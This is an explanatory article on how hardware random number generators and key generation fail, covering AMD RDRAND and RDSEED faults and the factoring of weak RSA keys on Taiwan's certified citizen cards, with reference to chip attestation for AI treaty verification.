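# Flawed Random Number and Key Generation in Certified Hardware

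## How a chip makes a key and proves its identity

Key generation is flawed when a device produces secret keys that an outsider can guess or compute. A cryptographic key is a large secret number. Passports, payment cards and servers use such keys to sign data, and anyone who works out a device's key can sign in its place without the recipient noticing. Guessable keys have turned up in national identity cards, in security chips and in other products that had passed formal security certification. The problem now matters for arms control too, because some proposals for verifying AI treaties rely on AI chips that sign reports about themselves.

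### Entropy

A key is hard to guess when it could have taken many values, and its length sets only an upper limit on how many. Cryptographers measure this unpredictability in bits of entropy. With n bits, an attacker faces about 2^n equally likely possibilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a worst-case version called min-entropy, defined as −log2(p), where p is the probability of the most likely value. As Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, if a source has m bits of entropy, the best possible guess succeeds with a probability of at most 2^−m.

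A 384-bit key should be one of 2^384 equally likely values, a number 116 digits long in decimal. If a fault limits the generator to 256 equally likely keys, the key in the device is still 384 bits long and still looks like noise. But the best guess is now right one time in 256, and −log2(1/256) = 8, so the key is only as hard to guess as an 8-bit key. An attacker who knows the 256 candidates can compute the public key for each until one matches the device's published public key. This takes about 128 tries on average, which a laptop can do in a second or so. The attacker must first learn which 256 values are possible, but buying another unit of the same model may be enough for that.

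The possibilities may not be equally likely, so the worst case matters. Sönmez Turan (2021), in *NIST SP 800 90 Series*, gives the example of a 128-bit key that is all zeros half the time and otherwise uniformly random. Its Shannon entropy, which measures average unpredictability, is about 65 bits. But its min-entropy, which measures the worst case, is only 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the all-zero key first succeeds half the time.

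Entropy is a property of the source, not of any one string it produces. A broken generator and a perfect one can both emit the same 384 bits, so nobody can tell from a single key how many others the device might have made. Sönmez Turan warns that even on long sequences, no set of general-purpose statistical tests can measure entropy. An engineer has to understand and model the circuit instead.

### From noise to random bits

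The entropy source is the circuit that turns physical noise into unpredictable bits. A useful example is the design AMD (2017) published for its Ryzen and EPYC processors, which includes figures for each stage. It starts with 16 ring oscillators. Each is a loop of inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and the loop never settles on a value. The loops have different prime lengths, from 3 inverters to 59, and tiny variations in their timing make their state at any instant hard to predict. The hardware samples all 16 loops on every cycle and gets one noisy bit from each.

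Those bits are not perfectly random, and AMD assumed only half a bit of entropy in each, or 8 bits per 16-bit sample. The next stage, conditioning, concentrates their entropy. The chip compresses 512 noisy bits, which by AMD's assumption hold 256 bits of entropy, into 128 bits with a function built on the standard cipher AES. Under NIST's rules, a designer can treat that output as having full entropy, meaning one bit of entropy per output bit. The chip repeats this process three times to produce 384 bits.

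These 384 bits become the seed of a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG), an algorithm that stretches a short unpredictable seed into a long random-looking output. AMD's DRBG produces at most 2,048 values of 32 bits from one seed, then stalls until it receives a new one. Software can use the processor instruction RDSEED to get conditioned entropy, meant for seeding other generators, or RDRAND to get DRBG output. Products do not always reach the design target of full entropy. NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E183* lists 29 bits of entropy per 32-bit output for the entropy source behind RDSEED in a later group of AMD processors.

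The DRBG adds no entropy. Barker and colleagues contrast it with dice, where seeing the dice on the table does not help anyone predict the next roll. Anyone who learns a DRBG's internal state can predict all its output until the next reseeding. A DRBG with only 256 possible seeds therefore has only 256 possible output streams. In AMD's design, each stream would run to 65,536 bits, enough for 170 keys of 384 bits. With a good DRBG, each stream would still pass statistical tests, so examining the output would not reveal the bad seed.

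For this reason the chip also checks its entropy source with health tests, which it runs on the raw samples before conditioning. AMD built in two tests. One fails if the same 16-bit sample repeats for too many cycles in a row, and the other fails if one sample appears too often within a window of 4,096. AMD sets the thresholds so that a healthy source triggers a false alarm with a probability of about 2^−30. If either test fails, the generator should stop and alert the chip's security processor. Both tests check the oscillators' output, so neither can detect a fault in a later stage.

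### From random bits to a key pair

A device makes a digital signature with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The two families of signature relevant here use random bits quite differently.

Elliptic-curve keys are the simpler kind. The standard fixes a curve and a starting point G on it. The private key is a secret whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, which is G added to itself d times under the curve's rule of addition. A computer can calculate Q from d almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover d from Q in feasible time on a large curve. For a 384-bit curve, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* gives a strength of roughly 192 bits, which means the best general attack takes about 2^192 steps. To pick d, a device can draw 64 more random bits than it needs and reduce the result to the permitted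 range. The extra bits make the distribution more even. Nearly any number in that range will work as d, so little can go wrong in the algorithm if the random bits are good.

The most common elliptic-curve signature scheme, ECDSA, also needs a new secret number for every signature. An attacker who learns that number for a single signature can calculate the private key, so a generator that fails years after the chip leaves the factory can still expose the key. NIST permits a variant that derives the number from the message and the private key, and suggests it for devices without a good source of randomness.

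RSA, the older family, needs prime numbers. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack*, set out key generation in four steps:

1. Choose two distinct large primes, p and q, and keep them secret.
2. Compute N = pq and φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1).
3. Choose a public exponent e that shares no factor with φ(N).
4. Compute the private exponent d, the number for which ed leaves a remainder of 1 on division by φ(N).

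The public key is N together with e. For example, the small primes p = 61 and q = 53 give N = 3233 and φ(N) = 3120, and choosing e = 17 then gives d = 2753. Anyone who can factor 3233 into 61 and 53 can compute φ(N) and then d. In a 2048-bit RSA key, each prime has 1,024 bits, and nobody has a practical way to factor such an N if the primes are well chosen. But if two keys share a prime, anyone with a computer can find it almost instantly by calculating the greatest common divisor of the two values of N.

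The textbook way to find a prime is to draw a random number of the right size, test whether it is prime, and try again if not. This is slow on a smartcard. Nemec and colleagues give three reasons a designer might instead assemble candidates from smaller random pieces: speed, resistance to certain factoring methods, and a certification rule that p − 1 and p + 1 must each have a large prime factor. An assembled prime may come from a much smaller set than its length suggests. RSA key generation can therefore lose randomness even when the chip's random bits are good, a problem that elliptic-curve key generation mostly avoids.

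### From key pair to identity

A key pair alone does not show which chip it belongs to. A certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate that ties the public key to a named device or party. CAs usually keep their own private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates and holds an organisation's keys.

On ordinary computers, the chip that proves its identity is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds keys and signs reports on the computer's state. Its device identity key, called the endorsement key, is unique to that chip. TPM vendors usually install this key and issue its certificate at manufacture, according to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019). A separate attestation key signs the reports, and Microsoft's *1.1 Glossary* describes it as a substitute for the endorsement key in identifying the TPM.

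Endorsement keys generally only decrypt, so a CA tests a TPM by encrypting a challenge that only the holder of the endorsement key can read. If the answer is correct, the CA certifies the attestation key. *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware*, guidance from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, covers attestation credentials that rely solely on trust in the endorsement key. In such a scheme, someone who guessed an endorsement key could answer the challenge and obtain a valid certificate for an attestation key held in ordinary software.

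CAs also hold certificates from other CAs, which makes a chain. NVIDIA ships some network switch trays with an attestation key already inside a TPM, and its chain has three levels of CA, from the top down: a root CA, an intermediate CA, and the facility CAs that certify devices at its manufacturing sites. Each CA has a private key that some generator produced, and a weak key does more damage the higher it is in the chain. A guessable device key exposes only one device, while a guessable facility key would let an attacker issue certificates for chips that don't exist.

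Two certification schemes are supposed to give buyers confidence in such equipment. FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test products against it, and the two governments validate the results. Other countries also rely on the standard. In its *Advisory on Migration from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3*, India's regulator, the Controller of Certifying Authorities, called for tokens, HSMs and secure elements to be validated under the newest version before 21 September 2026. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate a product against a written set of security claims. A certificate records the product, the national scheme, the assurance level and the period of validity. For example, the sec-certs entry *eMudhra Certification Authority (emCA) v4.0.3* lists CA software certified at level EAL4+ under Singapore's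 scheme until February 2027.

### The signed report and the verifier's check

A chip proves its identity through attestation, in which it signs a report on what it is and what software it runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100, an NVIDIA processor for AI work. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on the chip, where it can never change. At start-up, the chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and signs that key's certificate with the identity key. Because the firmware measurements are not secret and are the same on every chip with the same firmware, the attestation key can have no more entropy than the fused secret.

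The verifier first collects five certificates, two from the chip and three from NVIDIA's driver software. It replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, then checks the signatures up the chain and queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. Next it fetches the report and checks its signature against the attestation certificate. The report holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files, and a single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

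Microsoft's *1.3.2.2 Key Attestation* lists two alternatives to a chain of certificates as the basis for trust on Windows servers. An administrator can keep a list of known TPM keys, or can accept the client's claim that its key is in a TPM without proof.

NIST requires a verifier, before accepting a signature, to have assurance of the signer's identity, the validity of the public key, the signer's possession of the private key and, if the scheme uses a curve, the curve's parameters. None of these checks measures the entropy used to generate the key. A forger who has guessed the private key also possesses it, and the forged signature passes the same arithmetic as a genuine one.

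### Four places where generation can fail

The noise source is the most obvious possible cause of weak keys. Oscillators can stick, drift or synchronize with each other, and health tests are designed to detect these faults. In 2013, Bernstein and colleagues factored 184 RSA keys from Taiwan's database of citizen certificates, and Sönmez Turan attributes these weak keys to a low-quality hardware generator.

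The interface that carries random values to software, such as a register, a processor instruction or a driver, can also fail even when the noise source works. When RDSEED failed on AMD's "Zen 5" processors, AMD found that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction were affected but the 64-bit form was not, which suggests that the fault was in the interface rather than the oscillators.

An algorithm then builds the key. Infineon, a large maker of smartcard chips, shipped an RSA library that generated primes from too small a pool. Nemec and colleagues stress that their attack on it does not require a weak random number generator.

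The last part is the procedure that people or scripts follow to select the key to certify. A sound generator doesn't help if somebody certifies a test key or a key made elsewhere. CAs do mix up keys. In June 2025 the Indian CA eMudhra told Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that it had signed lists of revoked certificates with the wrong private key, and it had to publish six new lists. Testing a random number generator would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in which key eMudhra used, not in how strong the key was.

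A treaty verifier, the party that checks compliance with an agreement, would depend on all four at once. The host state, whose chips the verifier checks, would physically hold the hardware, and the verifier might see little more than signed reports. Those reports are evidence only if nobody but the chip could have signed them. A failure at any one of the four steps is enough to undermine that, because an attacker can target whichever step left the fewest possibilities. The host state would also be unusually well placed to find such a step. It could generate thousands of keys on its own chips and look for patterns, which is how Nemec and colleagues worked out the structure of Infineon's primes without seeing the code. If a weakness came to light later, a host state caught cheating could dismiss a damning report as someone else's forgery.

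## AMD processors that returned constants as random numbers

AMD has repeatedly shipped processors whose random-number instructions returned a constant, or one value far too often, while signalling success. Because software received no error signal, people discovered most of these faults through crashes and failed boots.

### The carry flag

RDRAND and RDSEED each give a program two results. The first is the random value, which can be 16, 32 or 64 bits wide as the program chooses. The second is the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets to 1 if the value is valid and to 0 if it is not. Lutomirski (2019), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, quoted this rule to AMD from the company's own manual and called it "crystal clear". (Linux developers title a patch after the part of the kernel it changes, so several patches below share that name.)

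Occasional failures are normal. If many programs read RDSEED at once, it can run out of fresh entropy, and it should then return 0 with the flag at 0. A well-written program checks the flag and tries again if it is 0. But if the flag is wrong, the program can hardly detect the failure from a single value, because even a perfect generator returns 0xFFFFFFFF, the 32-bit value with every bit set to 1, about once in 4.3 billion calls. A program could compare several values in a row, but the contract does not require that.

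Software checks CPUID, a list of features the processor reports, to learn whether the processor has these instructions. An operating system can hide a faulty instruction by clearing its entry in the list. This is a stopgap, because a program that doesn't check the list can still run the instruction.

### All ones after suspend

The oldest fault affected A-series and E-series chips that AMD sold before its Ryzen line. After the computer woke from suspend to memory, RDRAND returned all ones, with the flag at 1. In *Some AMD cpus with RDRAND fail to produce random numbers after suspend/resume*, Walton (2020) dates the first report to about 2014. According to LinuxReviews' *RDRAND stops returning random values on older AMD CPUs after suspend*, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, stopped using RDRAND. The underlying problem remained. In May 2019, a commenter on the kernel's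 bug report, *rdrand instruction fails after resume on AMD family 22 CPU*, was still asking for someone to raise the bug's priority.

By then systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, had made the fault hard to ignore. From version 240, it read RDRAND directly to make a unique identifier for each service. When RDRAND returned a constant, every service got the same identifier, so after a suspend the affected machines could not start or restart any service. Lennart Poettering, who leads systemd's development, proposed rejecting values that were all zeros or all ones. A program making cryptographic keys would probably have failed unnoticed, since it has no reason to check whether it has made the same key before.

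AMD sent a patch to the kernel developers on 14 August 2019, about five years after the first report. In *x86/CPU/AMD*, Lendacky (2019) blamed the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, for skipping steps that RDRAND needs during a resume. The patch hid RDRAND on two whole families of chips, 15h and 16h, unless the user overrode this, but it did not repair the generator. Lutomirski asked AMD to document precisely what went wrong. A BIOS mistake could explain why the generator stopped working, but it doesn't explain well why the processor kept setting the flag to 1. Walton and Poettering both thought the fault deserved an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

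Linux developers later added a boot-time sanity check of RDRAND's output (Phoronix, *Following Buggy AMD RdRand, The Linux Kernel Will Begin Sanity Checking Randomness*). In April 2026 the check flagged another family 15h chip, the embedded RX-421ND. Safonov (2026), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, called RDRAND on it 20 times and got zero every time. The kernel had stopped using the instruction but had left it visible to other software, apparently because the code that hides RDRAND on this family runs only in kernels that support suspend. C++ programs that used the standard library's random device crashed. A boot-time check also misses a generator that breaks when the machine first resumes from suspend.

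### Zen 2: all ones from the first boot

Ryzen 3000, the first processor line with AMD's Zen 2 design, went on sale on 7 July 2019. Within hours, players reported that the game Destiny 2 no longer worked, according to GameSpot's *Destiny 2 Is Broken On Ryzen 3000 CPUs; Update Is Coming Soon*. BetaNews' *AMD Ryzen 3000 causes boot problems for some newer Linux distros* (2019) quotes a launch review by Michael Larabel of the hardware site Phoronix, who found a different symptom. On his two test machines, Ubuntu 19.04, Manjaro and Fedora 31 got stuck early in booting because every systemd service failed to start. Ubuntu 18.04 booted normally.

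LinuxReviews' *AMD Ryzen 3000 series CPUs will not be able to boot* explains that both problems came from RDRAND. The instruction always returned 0xFFFFFFFF with the carry flag set to 1, this time even without a suspend.

AMD announced on 12 July that it had found the root cause and sent a BIOS fix to motherboard makers, and that it expected customers to have access "over the coming days". The statement, which appears in HotHardware's *Gamers Report Destiny 2 Won't Run With AMD's New Ryzen 3000 CPUs* (2019), gives no technical cause and does not mention random numbers. The repair then took longer than AMD had expected:

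- AMD withdrew the first version of the fix after a few days because of a technical problem, Tom's Hardware reported.
- On 30 July AMD released a Windows driver with a workaround for Destiny 2. Other affected software still needed new firmware, according to DSOGaming.
- Motherboard makers began to release working BIOS updates about a month after AMD's statement, by the account in Phoronix's *AMD Ryzen 3000 Series Playing Nicely With Latest Linux Distros*.

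Some users waited even longer for the fix. In a mailing-list exchange that autumn, Jerry Leichter complained that Asus had at one point issued BIOS updates that lacked AMD's fix despite being dated well after it. He also mentioned that WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections, went into a loop on its second connection, presumably because it kept drawing a number it had already used. Weimer (2019) replied in *0xFFFFFFFF is the loneliest number that you'll ever do*, asking whether AMD had repaired RDRAND or merely hidden it. Phoronix's successful boots don't answer his question, because systemd used RDRAND only if the processor listed it, so hiding the instruction would also have fixed the boot failure.

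### Why launch tests missed a constant

AMD told Larabel that it had tested mostly on Ubuntu 18.04, whose version of systemd was too old to trigger the bug. AMD's Robert Hallock admitted that the company caught the Destiny 2 problem only after launch. In a post reproduced in Overclock3D's *AMD launches a beta chipset driver*, he explained that the game was not in AMD's standard test suite because it is hard to benchmark reliably.

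This explains why AMD missed the symptoms, but not why it missed the constant itself. LinuxReviews' *AMD Ryzen 3000 series CPUs can't do Random on boot* includes a C program of about ten lines that calls RDRAND once and prints the value and the flag. Running it twice on a new chip would have exposed the fault. The idea of checking RDRAND was hardly obscure, either. LinuxReviews had written about the suspend bug two months before the launch, and Debian 10 could boot on Ryzen 3000 because it already had a patch for the older chips.

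Perhaps AMD did run such a test and the chip passed. A user in the forum thread *Ryzen 3000, Booting Linux, and You* wrote that a machine could restart into Linux without trouble if it had first booted another operating system that initialized the generator. The user guessed that automated tests missed the bug for this reason. That would fit the firmware skipping a start-up step, much like the suspend fault, but it is only one user's guess.

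If Zen 2 kept the health tests from AMD's 2017 design, either the tests were not running or the fault was downstream of the oscillators, but AMD has not said which.

### Zen 5: too many zeros

In July 2025, developers at the Xen Project (2025), which makes software for running virtual machines, followed Linux in disabling RDSEED on an AMD chip code-named Cyan Skillfish. RDSEED always returned 0xFFFFFFFF on that chip, while RDRAND worked correctly.

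The fault in Zen 5, AMD's newest design at the time, was harder to spot because it was intermittent. Gregory Price reported it publicly on the Linux kernel mailing list on 16 October 2025 (Price, 2025, *x86/amd*). He had run two threads on each processor core. One called RDSEED constantly, while the other helped fill about 90% of the machine's memory and keep it busy. Over 10% of the RDSEED calls that signalled success returned zero.

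A working generator returns a 16-bit zero once in 65,536 calls on average, so a rate of 10% is more than 6,500 times too high. For 32-bit values, it is over 400 million times too high. Price's post does not give the width. In a second version of *x86/amd*, Price (2025) proposed disabling RDSEED on all Zen 5 chips. Borislav Petkov, a kernel maintainer at AMD, responded by asking about the width but got no answer in the thread.

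Price also found that RDSEED rarely succeeded under load. In a stress test with many threads, only 0.33% of calls returned a value, compared with 99.99% for RDRAND. This may help explain why the share of zeros was so high. With so few successes, the processor would have to mislabel only about one call in 3,000 for 10% of the returned values to be false. This is a rough estimate, because the 10% and 0.33% figures come from different tests.

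AMD published a bulletin on 23 October and rated the flaw as high severity, 7.2 out of 10. Like Price, AMD described the problem as a "potential misclassification of failure as success". It warned that a local attacker, someone who can already run programs on the machine, might influence the values that RDSEED returns. AMD did not explain why the 16-bit and 32-bit forms fail while the 64-bit form works. It also noted that the report had not come through its own disclosure process, so the flaw was public before any fix existed.

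If a program builds a 256-bit key from eight 32-bit values, and each value independently has a 10% chance of being zero, about 57% of keys will contain at least one zero block. Most of these keys would still be safe, because a key with one zero block has 224 unpredictable bits left. But about one key in 1.4 million would have seven or eight zero blocks, and an attacker could find such a key in at most about 34 billion tries, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. Each 32-bit value has only 3.3 bits of min-entropy, a worst-case measure of unpredictability. Badly weakened keys would be more common if the zeros come in bursts, which seems plausible for a fault that appears under load.

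### Why Linux mostly escaped

Linux's own random number generator hashes hardware random values together with other unpredictable inputs, such as the timing of events inside the machine, so one bad source does little harm. Even if RDSEED returns only zeros, a 256-bit seed can still be about as hard to guess as it should be, provided the other inputs hold 256 bits of entropy. The protection is weaker on a machine that has just started and has collected little entropy from other sources.

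Jason Donenfeld, who maintains this generator, worked through a pessimistic case in the thread under Price's first patch. He assumed that RDSEED was the only source, which he said is never the case. By the time a program first asks for random data, the kernel has drawn 768 bits from RDSEED. Donenfeld estimated that a 10% failure rate would leave 688 bits, almost 2.7 times the 256 bits needed. That estimate reflects the average loss. In the worst case, 24 values of 32 bits with 3.3 bits of min-entropy each would give only about 80 bits, well short of 256 but still very hard to search. Petkov soon replied that, as far as he knew, only the 16-bit and 32-bit forms were affected, and Donenfeld concluded that the fault had no effect on the generator in 64-bit kernels.

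Programs that bypass the kernel and call RDSEED directly get no such protection. Donenfeld found an example in Qt, a toolkit that many Linux desktop programs use. By his reading of the code, Qt's system generator tries RDSEED first, then RDRAND, and asks the kernel only if both are missing. Another developer in the thread said Qt used the 64-bit form, so on Zen 5 it probably received sound values. The programs most exposed were therefore those that read RDSEED directly in 16-bit or 32-bit pieces and trusted the flag. H. Peter Anvin, a longtime kernel developer, argued in reply to Price that RDSEED must never fail silently on any vendor's chips, because ordinary applications use it too.

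Donenfeld also worried about RDRAND, because its DRBG takes its seed from the same source as RDSEED and would hide any runs of zeros in that seed. Petkov answered that RDRAND was not affected, again as far as he knew. Donenfeld could do little to check this, since the evidence was inside AMD's design.

### Should software treat zero as a failure?

AMD suggested three workarounds to use until new microcode arrived. Software could use the 64-bit form of RDSEED, an administrator could hide the instruction, or software could treat a result of zero as a failure and try again. On 30 October Donenfeld quoted the third suggestion on the kernel list and asked, "You sure that's such a good idea?" He gave no reasons, and nobody replied to him directly. Four days later Thomas Gleixner, another kernel maintainer, listed the zero check as one possible fix but added that fixing all the affected source code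 was impossible.

Excluding zero from the 65,536 possible values loses only about 0.00002 bits of randomness. If the only fault is that the processor sometimes labels an ordinary failure as a success, the check also removes every bad value. But AMD had described this only as a potential explanation, and a zero check would miss any value that the fault corrupted in some other way. It would also have missed the bad value on Cyan Skillfish, which was all ones. Retrying is also slow, because at the success rate Price measured under heavy load, a program would need about 300 attempts per value.

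Ubuntu's 2019 fix for systemd, described in Launchpad's *AMD Ryzen 3000 series fails to boot*, seems the better approach. It rejects values that are all zeros or all ones, then takes its random number from a different source instead of retrying the same instruction. The check still depends on knowing in advance what a broken generator returns.

### Getting the repair onto machines

Microcode can repair an instruction without a change to the silicon. The BIOS or the operating system loads it each time the computer starts, so a fix can arrive by either route. AMD released Zen 5 microcode for its EPYC 9005 server chips on 28 October 2025, 12 days after Price's post. Other products waited for firmware that AMD sent to computer makers, who then had to build it into their own BIOS updates:

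| Product line | Date in AMD's bulletin |
| --- | --- |
| Ryzen 9000HX | 10 November 2025 |
| Ryzen 9000 desktop, Threadripper 9000 | 25 November 2025 |
| EPYC Embedded 9005 | 2 December 2025 |
| Ryzen AI 300 | 15 December 2025 |
| Ryzen Embedded 9000 | 26 December 2025 |

On 28 October, before all of these were available, the kernel developers merged a patch (Price, 2025, *x86/CPU/AMD*) that hides RDSEED on any Zen 5 chip without repaired microcode. CPUID has only one entry for all three widths of RDSEED, so the patch hid the working 64-bit form along with the faulty ones.

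Disabling RDSEED broke some desktops. CachyOS, a version of Linux tuned for recent processors, had compiled Qt for chips with RDSEED. Qt looked for the instruction at start-up, did not find it and quit, and by 3 November several users could no longer reach their graphical desktop. Gleixner refused to exempt desktop and laptop chips, since they need working cryptography as much as any other system. Pavel Machek, another developer, described the choice as "security bug or broken boot, pick one". The conflict eased in mid-November, when *x86/CPU/AMD* (Limonciello, 2025) added repaired microcode versions for more Zen 5 models to the kernel's list, so that updated machines could use RDSEED again.

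Linux distributions were slower. In *Apply fixes for CVE-2025-62626 Solution*, Zaiden (2026) took charge of the microcode part of Ubuntu's bug report on 12 May 2026. The report still listed the microcode package and four kernel packages as "New" more than six months after AMD's first fix. Ubuntu users could have received the fix earlier by installing a BIOS update, but only if their computer's maker had issued one. New microcode does not fix keys that a machine has already generated, so its owner would have to find and replace those separately.

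### Certification

It is unclear whether any certificate covered these generators. Neither AMD's Zen 5 bulletin nor its July 2019 statement on Ryzen 3000 mentions a FIPS 140 validation or an entropy certificate. NIST's entropy certificate #E183 covers the source behind RDSEED in one group of AMD processors, but that is not evidence that anyone had certified the faulty chips. The AMD cases therefore show how a generator can fail in a mass-market product, but they can't be counted as failures of certification.

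## Certified cards and tokens with partly fixed random bits

Taiwan's citizen ID cards and a line of YubiKey login tokens had formal security certificates, but both sometimes used random values that an outsider could partly predict. The Taiwanese cards generated RSA primes from such values, and researchers recovered 184 private keys using only public data. On the YubiKeys, the main risk was to signatures, because a few weak signatures can reveal a private key even if the key itself is perfectly random.

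### Taiwan's citizen cards

Taiwan launched Citizen Digital Certificates in 2003. People use them to file taxes, register cars and deal with other agencies online. At a registration office, an official puts the citizen's card into a device, and the card generates its own RSA key pair. The Ministry of the Interior's certificate authority, MOICA, then signs a certificate for the public key and publishes it in an online directory. Most people have two certificates, one for signing and one for encryption.

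In March 2012, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded about 3 million certificates from the directory, which was open to anyone (*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, 2013). Roughly a quarter held newer 2048-bit keys. The rest held 1024-bit keys, of which only 2,086,177 were distinct because people who renewed a certificate often kept the same key. All 184 broken keys were 1024-bit keys, each the product of two 512-bit primes.

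### How a shared prime breaks two keys

The researchers began by looking for pairs of keys with a prime in common. Take the toy RSA key 3233 = 61 × 53, and suppose that another card has the key 4331, which also contains the prime 61. An attacker sees only 3233 and 4331. To find their greatest common divisor (gcd), the attacker divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and so on:

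- 4331 = 1 × 3233 + 1098
- 3233 = 2 × 1098 + 1037
- 1098 = 1 × 1037 + 61
- 1037 = 17 × 61 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 61, which is the shared prime. Dividing each key by 61 gives the other primes, 53 and 71, from which an attacker can compute both private keys. With real 1024-bit keys, the procedure takes several hundred steps, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

Two million keys make about two trillion pairs, so the researchers used a batch version of the algorithm, which in effect compares each key with the product of all the others instead of testing each pair separately. It ran in 45 minutes on four cores of a desktop processor and factored 103 keys.

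A working generator would have produced no matching primes. These cards were supposed to choose from roughly 2^501 primes, so the chance of even one match among the four million primes in the database would have been less than one in 2^450.

Shared primes were already a known problem on the internet, but mostly in cheap equipment. In 2012, two teams used the gcd method to break tens of thousands of keys, many from routers and firewalls without cryptographic certification. Years later, Kilgallin and Vasko collected 75 million RSA certificates from the internet for *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* and found that one key in 172 shared a factor with another. In a sample of 100 million certificates from public transparency logs, which record certificates that CAs issue, they could break only 5. They blame the gap mostly on connected devices with little entropy. *On the Security of SSH Client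 Signatures* (2025) applies the gcd method to keys that people use to log in to servers, and checks for very small prime factors in the same computation.

### Patterns in the primes

The shared primes on the Taiwanese cards did not look random. The most common one, which appeared in 46 different keys, is 2^511 + 2^510 + 761. In binary this is two 1s followed by 500 zeros and then a few mixed digits. The generator probably returned only zeros. The card's software then set the top two bits to 1, to make the number large enough, and searched upward for the next prime.

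The second most common prime, shared by seven keys, consists almost entirely of the pattern 001 repeated, with a small irregularity every 16 bits. Bernstein and colleagues worked out a recipe that explained nearly all the repeated primes:

1. Take a pattern of 1, 3, 5 or 7 bits and repeat it to fill 512 bits.
2. In each 32-bit block, swap the two halves.
3. Set the top two bits to 1.
4. Move up to the next prime.

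This recipe can produce only 164 different primes. Even if all 164 were equally likely, a prime made this way would have about 7.4 bits of entropy instead of 501, and the 46 repeats show that they were not.

The researchers also used the recipe to attack keys that shared no prime with any other key. They generated all 164 primes and tried dividing every key by each one, which raised the number of broken keys from 103 to 121. They broke four more keys using 9-bit patterns, but none using 11-bit or 15-bit patterns.

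Some primes followed a predictable pattern except for a few wrong bits. One is almost all zeros after its first two bits, apart from two short interruptions and the usual mixed digits at the end. The researchers wrote each such prime as p = a + r, where a is the pattern and r is the unknown error. If the wrong bits all fall in the bottom third of the prime, r has about 2^170 possible values, far too many to try, but Coppersmith's method, an algebraic technique for completing a partly known prime, can find it. Testing one pattern took about an hour on one processor core, so testing all 164 took about a week. A slower version of the method allowed errors in two separate places.

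| Method | Keys broken so far |
| --- | --- |
| Batch gcd | 103 |
| Division by the 164 patterned primes | 121 |
| Division by primes with longer patterns | 125 |
| Coppersmith's method, errors at the end of the prime | 172 |
| Coppersmith's method, errors in two places | 184 |

The true number of weak keys is probably higher. The researchers expected other settings to break many more keys, but stopped because they had made their point. Of the 184 keys, 81 shared no prime with another key, so a gcd test alone would not have detected them.

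### Why the cards failed

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2004), certified the card's Renesas chip under Common Criteria at level EAL4+ and found that its random number generator met class P2, the stricter of two classes in the German rules for such generators. The finished card, made by Chunghwa Telecom, received FIPS 140-2 validation at Level 2 in January 2006. A copy of the validation record kept by Cryptsoft, a security software company, includes the condition "When operated in FIPS mode".

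According to the researchers' SmartFacts website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the card's operating system had two modes. In FIPS mode, it monitored the random number generator for obvious failures and used its output to seed a second, hash-based generator. In the other mode, it did neither and made RSA keys directly from the raw output. MOICA estimated that about 10,000 cards went out in the unprotected mode because of "human error".

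If each of those cards made two keys, the 184 broken keys are about 1% of their output. The hardware generator therefore seems to have failed only some of the time, which would make the fault easy to miss when testing a few samples. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly why it failed. SmartFacts concludes from the primes that the generator often got stuck in a short cycle, but the researchers had no access to the design, which they asked the manufacturer to publish. Synchronized oscillators could cause such a cycle, though there is no proof that they did here.

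Renesas knew that software would have to monitor the generator. It gave customers the source code for a test program in the chip's user guide, and its *AE45C1 Security Target* (2004) lists the program as "Implemented by customer". The chip could therefore be certified and sold even though testing its generator depended on another company's software, and then on whoever chose the card's mode.

It is also unclear how much the checks in FIPS mode would have caught. FIPS 140-2 required a continuous test, which a card could satisfy by comparing each 16-bit output with the previous one. This catches a generator stuck on zero, but not one stuck on 001001001..., which produces the 16-bit values 9249, 2492 and 4924 (in hexadecimal) in rotation, so consecutive values always differ. A test that counts how often each value appears, like the second of AMD's two health tests, would easily catch this pattern.

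The hash-based generator would not have solved the problem either, because two cards with the same stuck output could still have produced the same prime. But hashing would have hidden the patterns, and SmartFacts notes that Coppersmith's method would no longer have worked. An outside examiner would then have had only the shared primes as evidence.

### The response in Taiwan

When the researchers reported the first 103 keys in April 2012, MOICA revoked only those keys' certificates and gave new cards only to their holders. Bernstein and colleagues strongly criticize this response, arguing that a repeated prime is evidence that the whole generator is broken, so every key made with that generation of hardware should be revoked. Their later results support them, because the 81 keys without a shared prime could also be broken, and MOICA's first response left those keys in use. They also give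 a hypothetical example in which each card puts its serial number in the top bits of its primes. No two cards would share a prime, but an attacker could still predict the primes.

The researchers sent a longer list in June 2013. MOICA then revoked the additional certificates and began contacting 408 registration offices to trace the remaining cards from the batch by hand. The newer 2048-bit cards showed no shared primes. SmartFacts rightly does not treat this as proof that they are safe.

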